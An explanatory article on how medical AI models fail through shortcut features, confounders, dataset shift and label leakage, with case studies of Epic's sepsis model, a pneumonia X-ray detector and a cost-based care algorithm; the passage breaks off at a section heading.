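# Predicting and preventing medical AI failures from the features a model relies on

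## How a model's features decide where it will fail

A medical AI model takes in data about a patient, such as an X-ray or a table of blood results, and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have a given disease. Developers build most such models by machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers until its scores fit the known diagnoses of many past cases. Nobody specifies what the scores should depend on, so they may come to depend on the outline of a collapsed lung, the patient's age, or the lettering that one hospital's machine prints in the corner of the image.

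A decision feature is any property of the input that changes the model's output, whether or not a clinician would recognise it. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on (clinical authors often write "dataset shift"). Two hospitals' data will differ in many ways, but most of these differences do not harm a given model's performance. The harmful ones tend to be those that affect a decision feature, so someone who knows these features can often predict where the model will fail.

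### Shortcuts and confounders

A shortcut is a decision feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, so it may stop predicting the answer elsewhere. The term "shortcut learning" goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), in which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued that many separately reported failures of neural networks were caused by shortcuts. For instance, a network that recognised cows well failed on pictures of cows away from grassland, because cows in the training pictures had nearly always stood on grass and the network had come to rely on the grass.

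In a small demonstration from the same paper, a three-layer network learned to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. Every star in the training set was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new drawings with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing once the researchers broke the link between shape and position. At least three rules would have worked on the training set, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data favoured shape, the rule people had in mind.

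Internal validation, which tests a model on held-out data from the training source, cannot tell such rules apart because the held-out cases contain the same accidental link. External validation, which uses data from another source, often can. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example by a metal token on the X-ray, and based its predictions on each hospital's pneumonia rate.

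*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* traced most of the performance of a group of research models to shortcuts. It warned that a shortcut may also hold at the outside hospital, in which case external validation will miss it. More data doesn't solve the problem either, because large collections preserve traces of workflow, equipment and coding habits. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, cautions that models may exploit these traces more efficiently as their capacity grows.

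Many shortcuts begin with a confounder, something linked to both the input and the diagnosis. If a hospital reserves one scanner for its sickest patients, that scanner affects the image and is also correlated with disease. Researchers use the terms loosely, and Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, list "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behavior" and "confounders" as names for the same phenomenon. It helps to distinguish confounders from the rest, because a confounder is a fact about the hospital and becomes a shortcut only if a model comes to depend on it.

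Not every feature outside the diseased tissue is a shortcut. Breast cancer is more common in women, and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model may serve patients worse without such information.

### Encoded and used

The model turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers from which its last layer computes the score. A model encodes a property if that property can be read from the embedding, and uses it if changing the property changes the output. Researchers look for encoded properties by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from embeddings. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports from such probes that disease models for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images all encode age,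 sex and race.

A successful probe does not show whether a model uses the information the probe finds. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) probed a chest X-ray model for patients' race. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the racial group. Probing a network trained only on everyday photographs gave 0.77 to 0.79, and probing a network with random internal numbers gave 0.67 to 0.75. The photograph network cannot have learned race as a step towards diagnosis, since it was never trained on medical images. The X-rays themselves contain information about race, and almost any transformation of them preserves some of it. A failed probe is still some evidence of safety, because a model cannot use information it does not encode.

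Brown and colleagues trained models to detect fluid around the lungs on two versions of one dataset. They removed the age difference between patients with and without the condition in one version and widened it to about eleven years in the other. They then compared models that encoded age about equally well, so that a probe could estimate a patient's age to within roughly nine years. Although the probe results alone would not have distinguished the two groups, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on the balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the skewed data.

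### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a model gives five patients scores out of 100. The two with the disease score 70 and 40, and the three without it score 55, 30 and 10. The clinic flags everyone above a threshold of 50, so it flags the patients at 70 and 55.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here one of two, or 50%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here two of three, or 67%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here one of two, or 50%. The AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The five patients make six such pairs, and the patient with the disease scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

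The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same while a model becomes unusable. If a new scanner raised every score by 25 points, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the clinic would flag four of its five patients and specificity would drop to 33%.

### An invented example: the chest drain

A collapsed lung occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that shows on an X-ray. Some research models have relied on drains to detect the disease, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) calls the drain a typical shortcut. Imagine a detector that flags every film with a drain and no others. Suppose its developers test it on 1,000 films from the training hospital, where many patients have already had treatment.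 An emergency department that X-rays patients before treating them then tests it on 1,000 of its own films. In each set, 100 films show a collapsed lung.

| | Training hospital | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Films with the disease that show a drain | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Films without the disease that show a drain | 45 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 5% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
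| Positive predictive value | 64% | 36% |
| AUROC (ties count as half) | 0.875 | 0.52 |
| Overall accuracy | 93.5% | 89.6% |

The detector misses 20 collapsed lungs at the training hospital and 95 in the emergency department. Anyone who knew that it flags chest drains could have estimated the emergency department figure without running the detector, by counting drains in a sample of the department's X-rays with known diagnoses. Even without a count, they could have expected more misses there, because the department X-rays patients before treating them, so few of its images will show drains.

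Overall accuracy falls by only 3.9 percentage points, which nearly hides the large drop in sensitivity. The fall is small because nine in ten films show no collapsed lung, and the detector correctly passes almost all of those. Its specificity even improves. A detector that never flagged anyone would be slightly more accurate, at 90%.

The figures from the training hospital also overstated the detector's usefulness. The 80 patients it detected there already had a drain, so their doctors knew the diagnosis. It missed all 20 patients without a drain, for whom an alert might have mattered.

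### Four ways a feature fails in a new setting

For forecasting, it is more useful to sort the changes between settings by their effect on a feature than by their cause. The feature's link with the disease may change, the feature may look different or be missing, or clinicians may change the behaviour that produced it. A single event can have several of these effects at once. Existing lists tend to sort changes by cause. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) groups them into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, has a similar list.

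The invented drain is an example of a changed link, because the tube looks the same in both places but is no longer associated with the disease. Links can also change for medically sound features. Older blood tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, were positive almost only in heart attacks, while newer, more sensitive tests are positive in a variety of conditions. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* notes the risk that a model trained on the old test would overrate a positive result from the new one. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert made by the records company Epic because the pandemic had changed what a fever meant. In the worst case, the link reverses, so a feature that pointed towards disease in training points away from it in use, and a model that relies only on that feature does worse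 than guessing.

A feature can keep the same meaning but appear differently in the images a model receives. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) gathered the settings of 498 breast X-ray systems in the United Kingdom. It found seven machine models, each with two to seven versions of workstation software in use, and some clinics that used their own image processing. The audit did not run any AI on the images, but it cites an earlier study in which an AI reader recalled about four times as many cases after an upgrade changed image sharpness in a way hardly visible to the eye. Resetting the AI's threshold brought the recall rate back to normal.

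Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found a milder form of this problem in Google's mammography system. On stored images, the system recalled 10.9% of cases from a newer scanner model and 6.3% from an older one by the same manufacturer. The team then ran it silently at 12 London sites, where its output did not affect care. It recalled 11.3% of cases at one screening service, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader, and 12.3% at the other, compared with 5.3%. The team had to adjust the threshold. The AUROC was 0.98 on both the stored and the new images, so, as with the five patients above, the system still ranked cases well but its original threshold was no longer suitable. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to a shift between the 2016 data behind the original threshold and the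 2023 cases, but did not trace it to one feature.

The way software records patient data can also change. Finlayson and colleagues describe a research model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly lost accuracy when the data management software changed, because the new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently.

Sometimes a feature's data never reaches the model. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* lists lost data connections among the main concerns after deployment. Doctors order many laboratory tests because they suspect something, so the pattern of missing values may carry clinical information, as *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes. If a model has learned to treat a missing value as a sign that nobody was worried, a lost connection will lower the risk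 scores of patients whose results don't arrive.

Clinicians' behaviour can itself be a strong feature. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order was associated with whether the patient survived three years, whatever the result. The timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did in 118 of the 174 tests for which the study compared the two. An order reflects a doctor's judgement, so a model that uses it relies on that judgement. If the hospital then adds the test to a standard bundle for every admission, the order no longer reflects a judgement about the patient, and the model overstates the risk.

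Even a small habit, such as marking the skin with a pen, can affect a model's performance. Finlayson and colleagues report that when researchers tested a commercial melanoma detector on the same lesions before and after marking, its specificity differed by up to 40%. Dermatologists, family doctors and patients mark lesions at different rates, so the same product could perform differently depending on who uses it. A change in behaviour usually also changes the feature's link with the disease. Such changes deserve separate attention because a hospital often decides on them in advance and can warn whoever maintains the model.

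### From research tests to a working order

Most documented shortcuts come from research tests, and few from products in use. The medical examples in *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), including chest drains and a hip-fracture model that depended on the scanner, come from research models. The melanoma detector was a product, but the skin-marking result came from a study of its performance on chosen images. Google's system ran without affecting care. Of the cases above, only the sepsis alert failed while clinicians were relying on it. The research cases show that these failures can occur and how, but not how often they occur in products on the market. Assessing a particular product therefore requires testing it on data from the hospital that will use it.

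The drain detector can illustrate the order of the work. Developers first list the features that could mislead the model, placing treatments visible on the film near the top. They test whether the model uses each one, for instance by erasing the drain from a film and checking whether the model still flags it. They then search for features that nobody thought to list. Next, they forecast the model's accuracy at the new site from the features it uses and how common those features are there among patients with and without the disease. If the forecast shows that the model would be unsafe, they retrain it or keep it out of departments that take films before treatment. They continue to monitor it after release, because a department may change when it takes its films.

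## The Epic sepsis model: a failure in use traced to doctors' own orders

Epic Systems sells software that many hospitals use to keep patient records. The software includes a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the risk is high. Epic's chief executive has said that the company's records serve 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Hospitals had used the model for several years before outside researchers showed that much of its apparent accuracy came from scores calculated after doctors had begun to act. The model is proprietary, so the researchers had to work from its scores and the times of doctors' orders.

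### What version 1 computed

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute lists fever, a high heart rate and a low white blood cell count among the common symptoms, which can resemble those of other conditions. No single test confirms the diagnosis (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, 2019). Early antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths, so an alert is most useful if it comes before a doctor suspects sepsis.

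Version 1 was a penalised logistic regression that Epic fitted to records from three health systems. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The penalty discourages large weights during training, so that the model fits fewer accidental patterns. Bennett and colleagues list its inputs as demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The output was a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of sepsis, and each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert.

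The medications included antibiotics. Suppose, with invented weights, that the score is 100 / (1 + e^−z), where z = −3.9 + 0.7 (if the patient has a fever) + 1.6 (if a doctor has ordered antibiotics). A patient with neither scores 2, and a fever raises the score to 4. At 12:05 a doctor suspects sepsis in a patient with a fever and orders antibiotics. At the next update, at 12:20, the score rises to 17, which sets off an alert because the hospital's threshold is 6. At 13:00 new blood results show that the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A conventional validation would count this as 40 minutes' warning from the model, although the doctor had ordered antibiotics before the alert.

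This is label leakage, which occurs when a model's inputs include information that exists only because someone already suspects or knows the answer. Antibiotic orders predict sepsis in any hospital where doctors recognise it, so external validation can miss this shortcut. The training labels probably made the leakage worse. Epic identified sepsis cases by billing codes, which hospitals assign based on the care they gave, and NHLBI describes Epic's definition of sepsis as based on sepsis-related treatment and care. The doctor's suspicion therefore affected both an input and the label the model learned to predict.

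An early sign of trouble came from a Colorado study whose authors included an Epic employee. Bennett and colleagues ran version 1 on 8,206 hospitalisations at five hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.62 for the warning score already in use there. But the model reached its alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff first drew blood to measure lactate, a test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The researchers noted that the model did not run in emergency departments, which may explain some of the delay.

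### The 2021 validation and the dispute over definitions

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested version 1 of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic's documentation gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, as Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

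The model raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. The patients it could have helped most were those it flagged whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. There were 183 of them, 7% of the patients with sepsis.

Epic disputed the findings, objecting that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Their threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts but missed more patients, and it would not have changed the AUROC.

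The dispute over how to define sepsis has more substance. The Michigan researchers counted patients as having sepsis if they met federal surveillance criteria, or if they had a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of one another. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but called a definition based only on billing codes "imprecise". Billing codes also do not record when sepsis began, so they cannot show whether a score came early enough to be a warning.

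The definition of sepsis can change the result considerably. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 of Epic's model on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three standard definitions and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. They also cite a study of version 1 that used billing codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. But Bennett and colleagues also used billing codes and got 0.73, below that range.

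The model's performance also varied by hospital. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of version 1 and got 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

### The timing test

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of version 1's accuracy remained when they ignored every score calculated after doctors had started to act. They used 77,582 adult hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis.

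For each patient with sepsis, they determined when the patient first met the formal criteria. They then looked for the first order of antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement, any of which suggests that a doctor suspects sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria.

The researchers used each hospitalisation's highest score up to a chosen cut-off time, because an alert fires the first time the score crosses the threshold. They calculated the AUROC from these maximum scores, then moved the cut-off time earlier and repeated the calculation. The sensitivity and positive predictive value below are for the hospital's threshold of 6.

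| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The figure of 0.87 includes scores from patients who already had sepsis by the formal criteria, so it is a poor measure of early warning. The figure of 0.62 is close to the 2021 result. On scores from before any sign of treatment, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the hospitalisations, so a positive predictive value of 5% is about what a hospital would get by flagging patients at random.

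A hospital can run this test without access to the model's code, because it already has a log of the scores and the time of every order. Scores from before the first order cannot reflect that order, its results or the treatment that followed. When the later scores are left out, a model that recognises sepsis from pulse, temperature and breathing should keep much of its accuracy, while the accuracy of one that depends on doctors' suspicion should fall sharply.

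The test cannot identify the input responsible. Kamran and colleagues repeated it with one type of order at a time. The AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when they kept only scores from before the blood culture, and hardly changed for fluids, at 0.61. When they grouped the orders, the AUROC was 0.49 before the first diagnostic test (lactate or blood culture) and 0.55 before the first treatment (antibiotics or fluids).

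Diagnostic orders tend to come before treatment, so cutting at those orders removes the effect of later antibiotics as well as some of the data on the patient's condition. This could explain why that cut lowered the model's performance more than the cut at treatment did, even if the antibiotic input was the only leak. The researchers suggest the antibiotic input as a likely cause, and the results are consistent with this but don't prove it.

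A separate study of data from 2019 and 2020 similarly concluded that the model seemed to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis" (quoted in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review).

### Do early scores fail only because they rest on less data?

A patient's record contains little early in a stay, so any model might do worse then. In the Michigan data, the median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria.

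Kamran and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they divided the patients with sepsis into five equal groups by the number of orders available when treatment began. In every group, version 1 did worse on scores from before treatment than on scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, so the lack of data could not explain the whole drop in performance. The gap was smaller in the groups with more orders, which suggests that the lack of data explained part of the drop.

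Second, they built a simple baseline model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits. It used no orders, so it had no direct information about what doctors suspected. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for predictions made before treatment, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

The baseline model thus lost 0.09 and Epic's lost 0.15. Having earlier and less data could account for about 0.09 of Epic's loss, and the remaining 0.06 is consistent with a reliance on orders. This subtraction is rough because the two models differed in other ways, but it suggests that leakage was only part of the problem. Removing the orders was also not enough to produce a useful early warning, since the baseline model was barely better than guessing before treatment.

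An alert that comes after staff first suspect sepsis may still help. In a trial by MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, emergency patients whose doctors could see the alert received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients given usual care. Staff may treat a patient faster when an alert confirms what they suspect. The timing test measures only whether the model can pick out patients nobody has yet acted on.

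### What Epic changed in version 2

In 2022, Epic released version 2, which replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, internal documents showed that the company now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use. Patel and colleagues reported that the recommended minimum was 35,000 hospital or emergency visits.

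Epic also changed the label, training version 2 to predict Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires both a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. In a statement copied in the AI Incident Database, the company said this definition did not exist when it developed version 1. It told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped choose it.

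The published studies do not show which inputs Epic dropped in version 2. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, write that version 2 addressed earlier methodological concerns, and they name the use of antibiotics as one problem with version 1, but they do not list the inputs. Dutta and colleagues describe version 2's inputs by category, and the categories still include medication administration and procedures. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, count 66 features but do not name them. Epic keeps the full description in a document for its customers, so a hospital that wants to know whether antibiotics are still among the inputs should ask for that document.

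### How version 2 performed

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own records. They calculated the AUROC twice for each system, once with scores from before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria and once with scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
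|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted, for cases detected | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site when the researchers excluded scores from after clinicians had acted. Version 1, which ran in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the criteria and positive predictive values of 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. Version 2 did better at every site, including on scores from before clinicians acted.

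Most alerts were still false, however, and no single threshold suited all four systems. To detect 60% of its sepsis cases, Michigan would need an alert threshold of 14, while Emory could use 37. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold, it would miss many more patients.

Some features of the study may have made the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers followed Epic's advice to discard scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet. This excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Version 2 was also already sending alerts to staff, and an alert can prompt orders that later count towards a diagnosis of sepsis. The share of patients with sepsis did not change after the introduction of Version 2, which makes it less likely that alerts had a large effect on diagnoses.

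The new label also depends partly on doctors' behaviour. These studies counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if someone had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so patients with unsuspected sepsis were labelled as not having it. The label may also come late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before Sepsis-3 onset. Removing every order from the model's inputs would fix neither problem.

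Dutta and colleagues also repeated the timing test at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston, where version 2 ran without showing its scores to staff. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC did not fall when they kept only scores from before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. They report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, but this fall is almost as large as the one from 0.62 to 0.47 in version 1.

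At the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the same cut at lactate lowered accuracy by at most 0.02. The Boston result may partly reflect a change in which patients remained in the analysis. A second accuracy measure, which tends to rise when the disease is more common in the sample, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 after the cut.

### How much of the gain came from removing the feature

Together, the studies show that version 2 can usually rank patients accurately by sepsis risk before doctors act, which version 1 could not do at Michigan. They do not show that removing antibiotic orders from the model's inputs caused the improvement, because Epic changed the model type, the label and the training data at the same time, and the studies of the two versions used different definitions of sepsis.

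Wong and colleagues could not assess the effect of local tuning because all four of their sites had tuned the model. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. They found an AUROC of 0.86 using the maximum score from each hospitalisation. That is within the range of the tuned models, so tuning is probably not needed for a high AUROC calculated this way.

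The same study gives a reason to distrust such figures. For patients with sepsis, it took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which ignores any earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis usually had short stays (median 4.7 hours), so the model had few chances to raise a false alarm about them. When the researchers instead checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Tuned versions did better on comparable measures, with 0.75 to 0.85 in the study by Wong and colleagues and 0.84 in the one by Dutta and colleagues. Tuning may therefore help, although the three studies calculated these figures differently.

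Epic, or a hospital with access to the training tools, could easily test the inputs directly. It could train version 2 twice on the same records, once with the medication and procedure inputs and once without, and run the timing test on both. If the two models did equally well before clinicians acted, the improvement must have come from something else.

Epic told TechTarget that the review by Patel and colleagues covered mostly first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model has local tuning built in (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). The distinction is fair, but Wong and colleagues report that, by Epic's own count, more than 100 organisations still ran version 1 in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

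## Listing the features that could mislead a model

Developers start looking for a model's decision features in the training data, before they examine the model itself. They trace how each group of patients entered the data: who referred them, which machine scanned them, what treatment they had already received and who recorded the diagnosis. They then list everything that differs between patients with the diagnosis and patients without it, since a model could learn to use any of these differences. For Epic's first sepsis model, antibiotic orders would have been near the top of the list.

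### How patients reach the data

The pneumonia detector described earlier, which did worse on X-rays from new hospitals, comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. In the Mount Sinai set, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH set and 1.0% in the Indiana set.

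The researchers attributed this gap to differences in patients and labelling. About 80% of the Mount Sinai films with a recorded scanner type came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The Indiana patients were all outpatients. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's films counted a film as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used.

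A network trained on films from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on films from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on films from the NIH alone. Distinguishing the hospitals raised the combined score but doesn't help within a single hospital. In Indiana, the network's AUROC was 0.815, higher than at either training hospital alone, so most of the drop from 0.931 came from losing the benefit of distinguishing the training hospitals.

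Developers can estimate how much such a feature is worth before they train anything. If a feature is either present or absent, a ranking that uses nothing else has

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of patients with the disease who have the feature − share of patients without the disease who have it).

Across the two training hospitals, 91.5% of the chest X-rays with pneumonia and 20.1% of those without it came from Mount Sinai, so predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they ranked their test X-rays by hospital alone. A high AUC makes a feature a priority for testing, but does not show that a model uses it.

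To test whether networks used the hospital as a feature, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but they varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on new films from both hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
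| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the disease rates differed between the training hospitals, the better the networks did at those hospitals and the worse they did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 films there showed pneumonia. Even so, the difference between results at the training hospitals and in Indiana was statistically significant for all four training sets with unequal disease rates, and close to zero for the set with equal rates.

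The same problem can arise within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable films from inpatient wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test films. The departments used machines from different makers, and the emergency films had black and white reversed and carried distinctive lettering. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the films themselves, so it is worth viewing films from each department side by side and asking the technicians who take them what differs. Recorded data about the films also needs checking, because some of the labels for front and side views were wrong.

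Later work has added features to the list. Cajas and colleagues cite biases related to sex, age and scanner maker in models that outline organs. Foundation models for pathology also carry signatures of the hospital that prepared the slide.

### What the label measures

The label also belongs on the list because it may measure something other than the illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that US health systems were using to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The product used a year of insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict the next year's medical costs, on the reasoning that sicker patients cost more.

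The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score at which patients were automatically put forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. The researchers suggest that poverty made it harder for some to get care, and that distrust or discrimination may also have contributed.

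The researchers found this by comparing the scores with a different measure of illness. External validation would not have caught it at any hospital with a similar gap in spending, because the algorithm would have predicted costs correctly there too. The researchers then trained three models the same way, each on a different label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% for the model that predicted total cost, 21.0% for the one that predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% for the one that predicted flare-ups of chronic illness.

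The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A trial version that used the same inputs and training process, but a label combining health and cost, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

A label can also come late, like the sepsis label that marked onset hours after clinicians would have started antibiotics. For each label, developers should write down who recorded what, and when, and how that record could differ from the illness.

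### Diagnoses that occur together

A model can also predict one diagnosis by recognising another. Cancer doctors choose some treatments by molecular markers, which are properties of a tumour's genes or proteins. Developers hope to predict these markers from ordinary microscope slides instead of separate laboratory tests. Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) studied such models in 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*. They first checked which markers in each dataset occurred together more or less often than chance would explain, which any team with a table of diagnoses can also do.

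Colorectal tumours with microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA, often also have a mutation in the BRAF gene. A model meant to detect the mutation can score well by recognising the instability. The difference matters because doctors treat the instability with immunotherapy and the mutation with drugs that block BRAF.

Tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks, could also mislead a model. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that, for certain markers, the AI models reached an accuracy of just over 80%, compared with around 75% for grade alone. Pathologists already record grade, so using it costs nothing extra.

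According to the replies to reviewers in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, models predicting TP53 gene mutations in breast cancer had an AUROC of 0.84 across all tumours but about 0.73 when trained and tested within one grade. The single-grade models had fewer cases to learn from, which may explain part of the drop. They still did clearly better than guessing, so the slides contain some information about TP53 beyond the grade. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies, likewise concludes that ordinary slides contain molecular information. A model may use both the marker's own signs and whatever accompanies them, such as grade.

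The most striking failure was in endometrial cancer, where a TP53 model's AUROC among high-grade tumours was 0.70 in the dataset it came from and 0.36 in another, which is worse than guessing. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to a change in the link between TP53 mutations and grade, with mutations more common in high-grade tumours in the first dataset and less common in the second. That can't be the whole explanation, because both figures come from high-grade tumours only, among which grade varies little. Two newer, larger models, built on a foundation model pretrained on 330,000 slides, fell less on the second dataset, both from 0.77, to 0.53 and 0.60.

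### Drawing a causal diagram

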